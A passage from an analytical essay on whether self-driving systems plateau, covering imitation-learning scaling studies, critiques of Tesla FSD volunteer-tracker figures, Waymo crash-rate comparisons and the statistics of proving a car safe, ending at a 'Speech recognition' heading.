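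Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy called DAgger (dataset aggregation). The partly trained model drives, an expert supplies the right action for each situation it encounters, and the model then trains on the old and new examples together. If the expert can recover quickly from any mistake, the total error grows roughly in proportion to the length of the trip instead of its square.

*Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (Rowe, Girgis and colleagues, 2026) compared this approach with plain imitation, using the same network for both in a fast simulator that draws vehicles as boxes. The expert was a smaller model that had practised for 25 billion steps with direct access to other vehicles' positions. Plain imitation levelled off at around 100 million steps of experience, while a version of DAgger in which the student drives every car in the scene kept improving. Once adapted to camera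 images and tested in a more realistic simulator, the plain imitation model scored 18.6, the ordinary DAgger model 30.1, and the model from the every-car version 33.2. This is good evidence that missing recovery examples cause at least part of the plateau.

A planner can also rely on the wrong cues. Holtz and colleagues reduced their planner's input from a 100 × 100 grid of scene features to a 25 × 15 grid. The planner then completed 57% of routes successfully, up from 36%, but its open-loop error hardly changed, falling from 1.45 metres to 1.43. With the full grid, the planner had often given weight to distant or hidden parts of the scene. Such shortcuts barely affect the average error over thousands of predictions, but they can cause a crash in the few situations where they fail.

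The form of a planner's output also affects how much it gains from more data. When some drivers pass an obstacle on the left and others on the right, a planner that outputs a single best path may average the two choices and drive into the obstacle. A diffusion planner starts from random noise and refines it into one plausible path, so it can choose a side. In the Mercedes-Benz study, the single-path planner did slightly better with little data, but its improvement slowed as the data grew, while the diffusion planner improved steadily up to the largest data set.

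This may also help explain Waymo's better result. Its model assigns probabilities to many possible movements, and at each simulator step it generated 128 paths and chose one that was close to the others and made progress. But Waymo's models also received tracked objects instead of images, and the models grew along with the data. Nobody has changed these features one at a time, so it is unclear which prevented a plateau. Baniodeh and colleagues counted a scene as a failure if the car made much more or much less progress than the human, so the decline in failures need not mean an equal decline in collisions.

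### Adding rare scenes and richer lessons

After the gains in safety slowed, Zheng and colleagues kept the total at 2 million demonstrations but included more examples of two manoeuvres that the model predicted badly. Increasing the examples of one manoeuvre from 4,972 to 21,836 cut its prediction error by 33%, and increasing those of the other from 643 to 2,569 cut its error by 25%. Based on the curve for randomly collected data, a 33% cut would take almost 15 million more demonstrations, compared with the roughly 17,000 added for the first manoeuvre.

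The returns on these examples still diminished. The figures imply exponents of roughly 0.27 and 0.20 for the two manoeuvres, not much above the 0.188 for the whole data set. Targeting works mainly because a company can quadruple a small category cheaply. *Scaling-Aware Data Selection for End-to-End Autonomous Driving Systems* (Dimlioglu, Chang and colleagues, 2026) turned targeting into a general method, which fits a separate curve to each category of driving and repeatedly adds data from the category with the largest predicted gain. The method outperformed other ways of choosing data while using up to 80% less data.

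Another experiment suggests that models don't need to train on every rare situation. Zheng and colleagues removed two types of scene from the training data, one of which was steering around obstacles on a highway. With 50,000 demonstrations, the model predicted the removed scenes worse than similar ones it had trained on. The gap shrank with more data, and the model eventually did better on the highway scenes than on the similar scenes it had trained on, apparently by combining fast driving with avoiding obstacles at low speed. A learner that only memorises, like the one in Hutter's theory of the long tail, could not do this.

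Developers can also get more from each recording. A planned path consists of only a few numbers, which gives a model with billions of parameters little to learn from. In *DriveVLA-W0*, Li, Shang and colleagues (2025) therefore trained models to predict camera images as well as the driver's actions. They tested two designs, one that converts images into a fixed vocabulary of codes and one that uses continuous values. The table shows the average distance between the model's planned path and the human's path, in metres.

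| Design | What it predicts | 70,000 frames | 700,000 frames | 70 million frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image codes | Actions | 2.85 | 1.54 | 1.48 |
| Image codes | Actions and images | 2.75 | 1.60 | 1.06 |
| Continuous values | Actions | 3.15 | 1.42 | 1.11 |
| Continuous values | Actions and images | 2.53 | 1.34 | 1.06 |

For the first design, the last hundredfold increase in data cut the error by 4% when the model learned only from actions, and by 34% when it also predicted images. That looks like a plateau that a better training signal removed. But for the second design, the same increase cut the error by 22% without image prediction and 21% with it. Li and colleagues conclude that predicting images amplifies the benefit of more data, but on this measure only the first design supports that. At the largest size, predicting images did reduce the collision rate for both designs, by 20%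 and 16%.

Jeon and colleagues examined what an imitation model had failed to learn by the time it levelled off. They used linear probes, simple classifiers that predict another vehicle's future position from the network's internal activity. If a probe predicts better from this activity than from the raw input, the network has computed something useful about where that vehicle is going. This advantage stopped growing at about 10,000 scenes. In near-collisions, information about the dangerous vehicle appeared too late. When the team altered the internal activity to correct the prediction for the other vehicle, the car's own planned path, also read out by a probe, often became safer.

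The model therefore seems able to plan around a danger once it has recognised it, but weaker at recognising it in time. A model that learned by trial and error in the simulator had far fewer collisions, and it made 99% of the possible progress towards its goals with at most 10,000 scenes. This also suggests that the plateau comes from imitation rather than a shortage of recorded scenes.

### The distance from driverless service

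None of these studies measures failure rates nearly as low as a driverless service requires. The best model by Holtz and colleagues completed 73% of its routes successfully, and red-light violations accounted for 19% of its failed runs. The closed-loop test by Zheng and colleagues and the test set used by Li and colleagues each had 100 scenes. Even a model that passed all 100 could plausibly have a true failure rate of 3%.

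Larger tests of the same kind would quickly become impractical. A 30-second run at 30 miles per hour covers a quarter of a mile. If a car has one serious failure every 100,000 miles, researchers would need about 400,000 typical runs to see one. They can concentrate on dangerous scenes instead, but then they need to know how often such scenes occur on real roads. The simulator built by Rowe and colleagues also cannot show debris, unusual obstacles or bad weather.

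High scores on short tests do not close this gap. *DriveZero* (2026) describes a model that outscored the human driver on NAVSIM, a widely used benchmark that scores a few seconds of driving at a time. On a harder version of the benchmark, adding simulated training data lowered the model's score in the first stage by 1.8 points but raised it in the more difficult second stage by 8.3. A developer who looked only at the first stage would have concluded that the extra data made the model worse.

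The fitted curves cannot be used to predict miles between crashes, because a prediction error in centimetres cannot be converted into a crash rate. Baniodeh and colleagues also warn that their range of computing power is too narrow to establish a power law for driving performance, and a parabola fitted their measurements of the distance between predicted and actual paths better than a power law did. Going from one kilometre between failures in NVIDIA's simulator to 100,000 miles would require an improvement by a factor of about 160,000, or roughly five nines, and none of the experiments here covers a range of even two nines.

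## What does the record on the road show?

Simulated tests are too short to measure serious failures, so the most useful evidence comes from public roads. The usual measure is distance driven between takeovers for cars with a supervising driver, and crashes per million miles for cars with nobody at the wheel.

### Tesla's supervised cars

Tesla sells a driver-assistance system called Full Self-Driving, which steers, brakes and follows a route while the owner watches and stays ready to take over. The company does not publish how often owners take over, and Electrek's *Tesla self-driving videos don’t do anything, give us the data* criticised this in 2025. The best substitute is the FSD Community Tracker, where volunteers report their drives. It classes a disengagement as critical if the driver took over for safety, for example to avoid an accident or stop the car from running a red light. Taking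 over because the car is in the wrong lane is non-critical, and a light tap on the accelerator doesn't count as a disengagement. Musk has twice shared the tracker's results approvingly.

In 2026, Roth extracted the tracker's data, which covered 93 releases and 387 testers, and for each major version chose the release with the most data. The last row of the table combines all releases of version 14 up to June 2026.

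| Release | Miles per critical disengagement | Date in Roth's fit |
|---|---|---|
| v10.12.2 | 128 | January 2022 |
| v11.4.4 | 208 | Mid-2022 |
| v12.6.4 | 209 | Mid-2023 |
| v13.2.9 | 395 | Mid-2024 |
| v14.2.2.5 | 1,051 | Late 2025 |
| v14 overall | About 1,950 | March 2026 |

By mid-2025, progress in this table appeared to have stalled. The distance had not changed between v11.4.4 and v12.6.4, and v13 had roughly doubled it, although Musk had promised a five- to sixfold increase. Electrek's *Tesla Full Self-Driving is stagnating after Elon said it is going exponential* put v13 at 495 miles three months after its release. Electrek's *Tesla Full Self-Driving hasn’t improved all year* (2025) then put v13.2.9 at 371 miles, less than its predecessor.

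Roth sees steady exponential growth instead. Roth fits a straight line to the logarithms of the six figures, giving the latest the most weight, finds a doubling every 0.97 years, and extends the trend to about 2031. Roth describes the curve as "93 sub-versions, R²=0.93", meaning that a line accounts for 93% of the variation. But the fit uses only the six figures, and an unweighted line through them has an R² of 0.93.

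Several of the dates are also wrong. Not Tesla App's *Update 2025.14.6 (FSD 12.6.4 & 13.2.9)* (2025) dates an update containing v12.6.4 and v13.2.9 to 11 May 2025. Version 12.6.4 may have reached some cars a little earlier, but drivers quoted by Teslarati were still trying v12.6.3 that February. BASENOR's *Tesla FSD V14.2.2.5 Arrives for AI4* (2026) puts the first release of v14.2.2.5 on 15 February 2026. Roth's code places the June 2026 figure in March.

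Correcting these dates but keeping Roth's for the two oldest releases lowers the R² of the unweighted line to about 0.7 and lengthens its doubling time from 1.2 years to about 1.5. The weighted doubling time hardly changes, because it depends mostly on the last two points. The corrected series looks less like steady growth. The distance nearly doubled in the roughly three years between v11.4.4 and v13.2.9, then rose about fivefold in thirteen months. If v11.4.4 came out later than Roth assumes, the slow period was shorter.

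The apparent stall from v11 to v12 is further complicated because v12.6.4 and v13.2.9 ran on different computers. Tesla Oracle's *Tesla rolls out FSD v13.2.9 with Spring Update 2025.14.6* reports that newer cars received v13.2.9, while cars with the older computer, called HW3, stayed on v12.6.4. The older computer could not run the full v13, according to the outlet's earlier article, *Tesla FSD v12.6 is a scaled-down version of FSD v13*. So v12.6.4 was a smaller contemporary of v13 rather than a step toward it, and it went half as far between critical disengagements.

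The stall may still have been real for some owners. If most v11 drivers also had the older computer, years of further work brought owners of those cars no measured gain, as one would expect if the computer capped performance. The figures for other v12 releases are inconclusive. Roth gives 177 miles for v12.3, with a plotted range of 48 to 307, and 273 for v12.5, with a range of 229 to 317. Electrek, using the same tracker, reported that v12.5 ended at 184 miles, below v12.3.

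Changes in who reports, and from where, can also move the average. Roth's figures by state range from 2,524 miles in Texas to 345 in California and 80 in Oregon. If half of the reported miles came from Texas and half from California, the combined figure would be about 610 miles. Raising Texas's share to 90% would increase it to about 1,550 with no change in the software. The share of city driving has a similar effect, since testers on v14.3 covered 1,750 miles between critical disengagements overall but 853 in cities.

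### The share of drives without a critical disengagement

The tracker also gives the percentage of drives in each month that had no critical disengagement. Roth's code contains these figures, and the last column here shows 100 minus each one, which is the percentage of drives with at least one critical disengagement.

| Month | Drives without one (%) | Drives with at least one (%) |
|---|---|---|
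| February 2022 | 61.9 | 38.1 |
| December 2022 | 90.9 | 9.1 |
| March 2023 | 95.2 | 4.8 |
| November 2023 | 82.2 | 17.8 |
| June 2024 | 96.7 | 3.3 |
| August 2025 | 88.6 | 11.4 |
| December 2025 | 99.2 | 0.8 |
| May 2026 | 98.2 | 1.8 |

The share of clean drives rose by 29 percentage points in ten months of 2022, then by only seven in the next 41 months. Some of that flattening was inevitable, since the share cannot pass 100%. The share of drives with a critical disengagement, in the last column, is a fairer measure of the later years. It fell by a factor of four in those ten months and by a factor of five in the next 41, so progress slowed, but much less than it appears from the first column.

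Progress was also uneven. The share of drives with a critical disengagement was 4.8% in March 2023 and 5.5% in April 2025, with large swings in between, so the tracker shows no net improvement on either scale over those two years. Improvement came later, as v14 spread. The monthly figures mix old and new releases on old and new computers, so they describe what the volunteers experienced, and the newest software may have improved sooner than the average did.

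### The apparent collapse of version 14

In the tracker's figures, v14.1 went 9,263 miles between critical disengagements, about 20 times as far as v13. The figure then fell to 1,642 miles for v14.2 and was 1,750 for v14.3. Roth tested three possible explanations for the drop: inexperienced testers had diluted the sample, the software had got worse, or v14.1's figure was based on too few events.

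Dilution was plausible because v14.1 went only to early-access users, while v14.2 came with a free 30-day trial for about 1.5 million vehicles. Roth therefore excluded testers who had driven less than 50 miles. The share of drives without a critical disengagement stayed at 98.9% for v14.2 and 99.0% for v14.3, so those testers did not cause the low figures. But the filter still includes newcomers who drove more than 50 miles, which is easy to do in a 30-day trial.

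For v14.1, the filter did matter. The share of clean drives was 99.8% with the filter and 99.4% without it, so removing the filter triples the share of drives with a critical disengagement, from 0.2% to 0.6%. Roth calls differences of this size negligible. Roth makes a bigger mistake, also by focusing on the large number, in arguing that the share of clean drives "barely moves" between v14.1 and v14.2. With the filter, it fell from 99.8% to 98.9%, so drives with a critical disengagement became roughly five times as common. That matches the fall in miles and cannot be evidence against it.

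Roth tested whether the software had become worse by comparing each tester's results on v13 and v14. Seventeen testers had usable figures for both versions. Their share of clean drives rose by an average of 1.6 percentage points, and 12 of them improved. If each tester were equally likely to improve or decline, 12 or more would still improve about 7% of the time. The sample also includes only people who had a critical disengagement on both versions, while 76% of v14 tester records have none. Above all, the test compares v13 with v14, so it cannot show whether v14.2 was worse than v14.1.

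Roth favours the third explanation, too few events. Chance matters a great deal when events are rare. If testers record ten critical disengagements in 20,000 miles, the best estimate is one per 2,000 miles, but a 95% confidence interval runs from about one per 1,100 to one per 4,200, or about a factor of two either way. The uncertainty shrinks with the square root of the count, so with 100 events it is about 20% either way. These figures assume that events are independent, and the true uncertainty is larger if several come from one careless driver or one bad junction.

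Electrek's reports on v13.2.9 show both situations. The first figure, 371 miles per event, came from a little over 5,000 miles of driving, or about 14 events. That gives a range of roughly 210 to 650 miles, which is too wide to establish a decline. A later figure of 342 miles came from 40,000 miles of driving, or about 117 events. The other v13.2 releases averaged more than 500 miles per event over more than 50,000 miles. Chance alone would rarely produce a gap that large, though a different mix of drivers and roads might.

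Although Roth writes that the confidence interval for v14.1 is extremely wide, the plotted interval runs only from 9,138 to 9,388 miles. An interval that narrow would require about 21,000 critical disengagements and nearly 200 million miles of driving, but in 2025 Electrek described the whole data set as hundreds of thousands of miles. The plotted interval must therefore be an error or represent something else.

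Roth does not report how many events the peak is based on, and that number would largely determine whether chance could explain the later fall to 1,642 miles. If there was one event in 9,263 miles, the true distance between events could be as low as about 1,660 miles, and the fall could be explained without assuming bad luck in later releases. If there were three events in 28,000 miles, the true distance is unlikely to be below 3,200 miles, and chance alone would not explain the fall. The most likely explanation is a very small number of events, combined with early testers who drove in easier conditions or took over less readily.

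The latest figure in Roth's series, 1,950 miles for v14 overall, is higher than the figure for either v14.2 or v14.3, presumably because it includes the peak at v14.1. Roth speaks of a five- to eightfold gain over v13, but the plotted averages for v14.2 and v14.3 are about four times the 444 miles for v13.2. That is still the largest improvement in the series.

One decline does look real. The share of drives without any disengagement, critical or not, fell from 83.1% on v14.2 to 64.5% on v14.3. Ordinary disengagements are common enough that a change this large is unlikely to be noise, and removing low-mileage testers made no difference. Owners reported phantom braking and navigation failures on v14.3.2, after Tesla rewrote part of the software that prepares the network for the car's computer. Roth traces the drop to that version and sees a recovery in v14.3.3. That release also introduced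 a new way of logging the reasons for disengagements, which may have led drivers to record more of them.

### How many miles prove that a car is safe?

A record with no failures also sets only an upper limit on the failure rate. In July 2026, Tesla's AI chief said that the company's robotaxis had driven more than 380,000 unsupervised miles with "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*). If incidents happen at a rate of *r* per mile, the chance of seeing none in *n* miles is *e*<sup>−*rn*</sup>, which falls to 5% when *rn* is about 3. The record therefore excludes, with 95% confidence, only rates above about one incident per 127,000 miles.

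For comparison, Waymo estimates that human drivers have 3.77 crashes with a reported injury per million miles on the city streets where its taxis operate. At that rate, an average driver would drive 380,000 miles without such a crash about one time in four. Tesla also did not define "notable". Roth makes a similar mistake with Nevada, assuming that the true average distance between critical disengagements is more than 21,363 miles because testers drove that far without one. The data rule out only averages below about 7,100 miles.

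In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated how many miles a developer would need. They used the American rates for 2013 as benchmarks and assumed 95% confidence throughout.

| What the developer wants to show | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than the human rate, after no failures at all | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
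| The rate to within 20%, if it equals the human rate | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| The rate is 20% below the human rate, with an 80% chance of detecting this | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The second row follows from the square-root rule. Measuring a rate to within 20% takes about 96 events, and human drivers cover 8.8 billion miles for every 96 deaths. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 400 years to cover that distance. Kalra and Paddock conclude that developers cannot "drive their way to safety" before release, and that measurement gets harder as cars improve, because a better car produces fewer failures to count.

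A very large improvement over human drivers is easier to prove, however. If a car caused 80% fewer deaths than human drivers instead of 20%, there would be an 87% chance of proving that it is safer after about 580 million miles. A commercial fleet of thousands of cars could drive that far in a reasonable time, though ten or a hundred cars could not. It would still be far harder to prove that the next software release is 20% better than the last than to prove that the fleet is better than people.

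For the same reason, a developer can have trouble telling whether its own product has plateaued. If serious failures happen once per 100,000 miles, the developer needs nearly ten million miles on each version to measure the failure rate before and after a release to within 20%. By the time a small fleet has driven that far, the developer will have replaced the software several times.

### Waymo's first decade and what followed

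Google started the project that became Waymo in 2009. Kalra and Paddock report that by 2015 its 55 cars had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode, almost always with a trained operator ready to take over. The project took ten years to drive its first 10 million miles and one year to drive the next 10 million, according to Kothari's *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*. Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, then expanded to San Francisco in 2022 and Los Angeles in 2023.

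Waymo now counts only miles with no human driver. The total through September 2025 was 127 million, according to CleanTechnica's *Waymo Safety Hub Update Features Data From 127 Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2025). Waymo (2026) reported in March 2026 that it had passed 170 million. The total through June 2026 was 271.3 million. The fleet has been adding about 50 million miles a quarter, according to El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026).

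Somebody extrapolating from 2015 would have badly underestimated this mileage. But mileage depends on how many cars the company buys, how many cities admit them and how many people want rides, so it doesn't show how fast the software is improving. The quarterly additions have been roughly level in 2026, but the driving may still be getting better. The software may also have improved during the slow first decade, since a company may reasonably keep its fleet small until it trusts the car.

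The crash figures measure the driving more directly. Waymo's latest table compares its cars with human drivers on the same kinds of street.

| Outcome | Waymo, crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |

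The first row is based on only about three serious crashes, compared with 58 expected of human drivers. This clearly indicates a reduction, but with so few crashes, its true size could be anywhere from about 85% to 99%. The third row is based on about 180 crashes, so its estimate is much more precise.

Waymo made these calculations itself, and one of its adjustments favours it. Because people fail to report many crashes to the police, it raises the human injury rate to allow for the 32% it assumes go unreported. Without that adjustment, the reduction would be about 74% instead of 82%. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body that insurers fund, independently found a similar reduction in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Over about 50 million miles between 2021 and 2024, Waymo's cars had 81% fewer injury crashes than human drivers,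 and 68% fewer crashes of the kind that people would normally report to the police.

The institute's overall figure comes from 64 driverless crashes, and the results vary by city. Waymo had 76% fewer reportable crashes in Phoenix, 35% fewer in San Francisco, and 4% more in Austin, where it had driven little. Critics quoted in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) object that the human average includes old cars and distracted drivers, so part of the gap may reflect good automatic emergency braking. Phil Koopman, a safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, adds that overall crash rates understate traffic jams and odd failures that injure nobody. Such failures are also part of the long tail, so crash rates don't fully measure it.

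Raw crash counts have the opposite problem because they include very minor collisions. Infobae cites 797 Waymo crashes in six months of federal records, which include any contact with a person, vehicle or object. In 41% of the vehicle collisions that Waymo reported, both vehicles' speeds changed by less than one mile per hour.

Waymo reported 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers in its March 2026 update, and the figure was the same in the June update and the latest one. These figures are averages over the whole record, so a recent improvement would show up slowly. The company was also expanding. Waymo (2026) cites this as evidence of consistency, since the same rate on harder routes would mean a better driver.

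Waymo's crash rate may also have a floor, because its figures include crashes that other people caused. Of its roughly 180 injury crashes, 88 were collisions between the front of one vehicle and the rear of another. Waymo had 48% fewer crashes of this type than human drivers, compared with 96% fewer at intersections. Retraining a car can do little to stop another driver from running into it while it waits at a red light. If such crashes make up a growing share of the remaining ones, the overall rate will level off even while the car's own mistakes keep getting rarer.

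### Avoiding part of the long tail

Waymo's record also benefits from limits on where its cars drive. Auto.cz's *Waymo hlásí o 82 % méně nehod se zraněním* points out that the measured areas get practically no snow, and Quartz (2026) reports that the cars travel only on city roads that the company has mapped in advance. The human benchmark also leaves out freeways.

Suppose a driving system has ten serious failures per 10,000 miles across a whole country. Six happen in snow or on ice, three on road layouts that it cannot work out in time, and one for other reasons. A company that operates the same system in a warm city and maps every street would see about one failure per 10,000 miles, a gain of one nine of reliability without any retraining. Limiting where the system drives and mapping the streets removes part of the tail the system would have to learn, so the company can use its data on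 the situations that are left.

Detailed maps help within the area too. Storing the known features of a street in a map leaves more of the car's computing power for what is new, such as a detour or a temporary stop sign. Waymo has to keep its maps up to date, and each new city adds some of the situations it had avoided. So far, this seems to have done little harm to safety. In Atlanta, a recent addition, Waymo had 87% fewer injury crashes than human drivers over 8.6 million miles. That is good evidence about how the cars perform in another warm city, but weak evidence about how they would perform in a Minneapolis winter.

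Roth argues that Tesla will overtake this approach because software trained on all roads improves everywhere at once. But Roth's own figures suggest large differences between places. Testers in Texas went about 30 times as far between critical disengagements as testers in Oregon. A system can improve everywhere and still become good enough in Texas years before it does in Oregon.

### Tesla's driverless miles and the end of Cruise

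Tesla itself has limited its driverless service to certain areas. It launched its robotaxis in Austin in June 2025 with safety monitors on board, and later removed the monitors in most places. By September 2026, the cars ran without supervision between 6 a.m. and 10 p.m. in six cities in Texas and Florida, according to Teslarati's *Tesla crosses major Unsupervised Self-Driving milestone* (2026). On 3 September, Tesla announced that they had covered one million unsupervised miles. About 620,000 of those miles came in the six weeks after the July announcement. The company did not break down the total by city.

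On 2 December, Tesla announced 10 million "autonomous" miles. Kothari notes that the total may include supervised rides, or testing before the paid service began. If all of it were unsupervised, the fleet would have driven nine million miles in 13 weeks. That is an average of nearly 700,000 a week, compared with about 100,000 a week during the summer. Weekly mileage would have had to grow by about 20% every week, reaching about 1.7 million by the end. With the roughly 1,300 cars that Kothari cites, each car would then be driving about 1,300 miles a week, compared with about 1,000 for each of Waymo's. Such growth is possible, since Tesla had spoken of double-digit weekly growth, but the announcement does not establish that it happened.

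Kothari calls Tesla's early growth substantially faster than Waymo's. But Tesla launched its service in 2025, with a car factory and a decade of other people's experience to draw on, while Waymo started in 2009. Tesla has not published crash rates that researchers could compare with Waymo's. Even if all of Tesla's 10 million miles were unsupervised and free of serious injuries, a human driver at the rate Waymo uses as its benchmark would have about a one-in-eight chance of driving that far without a serious injury.

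Cruise, which belonged to General Motors, shows another way for a deployment record to end. In October 2023, one of its driverless cars in San Francisco struck a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path, then dragged the victim along the road. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits that month, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi service in December 2024. The closure followed from one severe failure, the company's handling of it and the cost of continuing, so nobody could have predicted its date from a learning curve. Researchers also can't compare Cruise's crash rate with Waymo's, because the insurers' institute identified 50 Cruise crashes serious enough to report to the police but had no mileage to divide them by.

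### Why California's reports cannot rank companies

Since 2014, California has required companies that test self-driving cars on its roads to report every time a safety driver takes over because of a technical failure or another concern. Journalists and investors have often ranked the companies by miles driven per takeover. The California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026), which announces the latest reports, says the reports are not designed for such comparisons.

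The reports cover more than nine million test miles in the year to November 2025. They exclude driving under a deployment permit (such as Waymo's commercial service), testing in other states, and systems that require constant human supervision (such as those in Tesla's customer cars). The reported takeover rates also depend on the purpose of the test. A company that tries new software in downtown San Francisco at night and tells its drivers to take over early might report a takeover every 5,000 miles, while one that repeats a familiar suburban route might report one every 50,000, even if its car is no better.

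Roth's comparison of the tracker with Waymo has this problem. Waymo supposedly removed its safety drivers at about 30,000 city miles between disengagements, but Roth cites no source for that threshold. Even if it is right, a professional test driver following company rules and a Tesla owner commuting will take over for different reasons.

Takeover rates cannot be converted into crash rates either. Tesla reports one major crash per 5.3 million miles of supervised driving. Roth divides that by 1,950 miles per critical disengagement to get about 2,700 critical disengagements per crash. But the drivers in those cars had already prevented most of the crashes, so the ratio indicates how rarely a takeover comes too late, not how many of the 2,700 disengagements would have ended in a crash with nobody at the wheel.

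California proposes to replace its disengagement reports with reports of events that depend less on a driver's judgement. These events include vehicles getting stuck, traffic violations that police record, and hard braking on faster roads. The state defines hard braking as deceleration of more than 5 metres per second squared that lasts at least half a second and reduces speed by at least 3 metres per second. Companies would also have to report their mileage in both testing and commercial service. Hard braking is far more common than serious crashes, so it could reveal a plateau in progress after far fewer miles, provided that less hard braking also means fewer crashes.

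## What ends a plateau?

In the volunteers' records, Tesla's supervised cars made little progress for about two years, then improved several-fold in just over a year. A plateau like that could end because engineers continued the same work or because they changed their method. Tesla, speech-recognition laboratories and language model developers all changed their methods around the time progress resumed, although more data and computing power also helped.

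### Tesla's move from single images to video

Until about 2019, Tesla's networks analysed one camera image at a time. Karpathy explained the limits of this design at its AI Day in August 2021, in a talk that pharath transcribed. The design was good enough for keeping a car in a highway lane, but not for Smart Summon, a feature in which the car drives itself across a car park to its owner. The network marked kerbs well on each image, but the car needed to know where they were on the ground, which requires a very accurate distance for every pixel. For a camera 1.4 metres above the road, misjudging the slope by half a degree can shift the estimated position of a kerb 20 metres away by about three metres.

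A large nearby vehicle could span five of the eight cameras, so no single image showed all of it. Programmers wrote code to combine the separate results but found it extremely hard to tune.

The new network processed all eight images together and combined them into one map of the surroundings. Tesla then gave it two kinds of memory. One stored camera data at short time intervals, so the network could track a vehicle that passed behind another. The other stored data each time the car had travelled a fixed distance, so the network retained the lane markings during a long wait at a red light. The resulting video network's speed estimates nearly matched those from radar.

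People had to label the data differently too. They marked objects once in a three-dimensional reconstruction instead of outlining them on each image, and software copied the labels to every camera and frame. In the interview transcribed by Coconote, Musk recalled that labelling a ten-second clip took several hours at first. He had told investors in early 2020 that labelling all eight cameras together was about a thousand times more efficient, according to Teslarati's *Tesla 3D labeling is the next big leap for Autopilot*. Tesla's engineers later said it was about 100 times more efficient, according to Full Stack Economics' *Tesla is finally getting serious about self-driving*.

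CleanTechnica's *Tesla Autopilot/FSD Labelers Increasingly … On Autopilot* dates the diminishing returns from labelling single pictures to around mid-2019. In August 2020, Musk wrote that Autopilot had been "trapped in a local maximum" and promised a "quantum leap" within six to ten weeks, in posts collected in CleanTechnica's *10 Tesla Autopilot, Full Self Driving, & Dojo Development Updates* (2020). A limited test release followed that October. Karpathy showed the improvement in side-by-side videos but gave no failure rates. This is still the clearest case of a ceiling in Tesla's history, because the old network's input lacked the necessary information.

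### From written rules to learned driving

The video network detected what was around the car, but programmers still wrote most of the rules for what the car should do next. At AI Day, Ashok Elluswamy, who led the planning team, used a parking problem to show why this approach could not keep improving. A planner that always headed straight for the space kept running into obstacles and backing up, and it examined 400,000 possible positions before finding a way in. Giving it a route to follow cut that to 22,000. With a neural network to identify promising moves, it needed only 288. Programmers could have added a rule for avoiding cones, but that rule would not have helped with other obstacles.

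Dividing the software into separate parts also loses information. If the part that detects objects can report only a deer's position and speed, the planner doesn't receive the deer's posture, even when that posture makes it obvious in the video that the deer is about to jump into the road. Elluswamy called the boundary between perception, prediction and planning "ill-defined" in a post that qwagrox quoted.

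Tesla responded with end-to-end learning, in which a mistake in steering or braking leads to corrections in every layer of the network, including those that process the images. The network can then learn for itself what information from the images to pass on. In Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving*, one of Elluswamy's examples is deciding whether to avoid a puddle by briefly entering an empty oncoming lane. Version 12, which reached customers in early 2024, replaced more than 300,000 lines of code for city streets, according to the release notes quoted in Electrek's *Tesla finally releases FSD v12, its last hope for self-driving*.

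The learned planner was poor at first. According to Walter Isaacson's biography of Musk, quoted in Greenspun (2023), it did not work well until Tesla had trained it on at least a million video clips, and it became really good after 1.5 million. In the volunteers' records, an early release of v12 drove no farther between critical disengagements than v11 had.

Highway driving switched to end-to-end learning only at the end of September 2024, according to Fortune (2025). The average for v12.5 therefore mixed two designs, and comparing it with v13 made progress look faster than it was. Highway gains measured only from the switch were much closer to linear. City driving had switched months earlier, but the distance between critical interventions there still rose from 21 miles to 40. Because the switch came before that gain, the gain must have come from later improvements or from differences in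 the cars and drivers.

Waymo has also adopted end-to-end training but keeps three separate modules, according to Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think*. Waymo's co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, agrees that engineers cannot simply list the variables a good driver needs, but he considers a single undivided network "wildly inadequate" for full autonomy, partly because engineers cannot test its parts separately. Waymo had offered driverless rides to the public for years before it described this design. Hand-designed boundaries between modules may therefore slow progress without preventing a car from driving itself, at least when the car has detailed maps and laser scanners.

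### Tesla's larger models

The case for a ceiling is weaker for Tesla's latest redesign. A network with more parameters can represent more complicated patterns, and Electrek reported that Musk announced a model with about ten times as many in August 2025. Version 14 arrived that October, but Musk later said the large model would be v15, not v14, according to techAU's *Tesla FSD V15 is rolling out with new Reality View*. Tesla has published no parameter counts, so outsiders cannot tell how much of v14's improvement came from size.

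It is unclear whether Tesla's v13 had reached a ceiling. Tesla blamed the lack of major updates in 2025 on its work on the robotaxi service, according to Electrek (2025). If its engineers were busy with the robotaxi service, customers' cars would have stopped improving even if the design could still have been improved.

Musk's timetable for the larger model kept slipping. In December 2025 it was due in January or February, according to Teslarati's *Tesla FSD's newest model is coming* (2025). By April, Musk was saying that the small model had improved so fast that the large one had not caught up, as Tesla North's *Tesla FSD v15* (2026) reports. Musk had also described v14.3 as the last big piece of the puzzle, but after its release he told investors that v15 would completely overhaul the software, according to the transcript from Equibles. Electrek (2026) called this a perpetually moving goalpost.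 That criticism of the promises is fair, but a team that replaces its design every year or two may still be making progress.

Tesla began releasing FSD v15 on 21 November 2026. According to *Tesla FSD v15 starts rolling out in US* (2026), the company credits a new vision encoder, the part of the network that processes images, with improving the rate of critical interventions 25-fold. Tesla trained the encoder on millions of internet videos. The company has not defined a critical intervention or said what the improvement is measured against. One of its engineers said the difference shows up only over millions of miles.

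If Tesla counts roughly the same events as the volunteers, a 25-fold improvement should appear much sooner. At v14's rate of one critical disengagement per 1,950 miles, the volunteers would record about 51 in 100,000 miles, and the improvement would reduce that to about two. They should therefore be able to confirm the claim within weeks, unless Tesla is counting something much rarer, such as collisions.

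### Speech recognition

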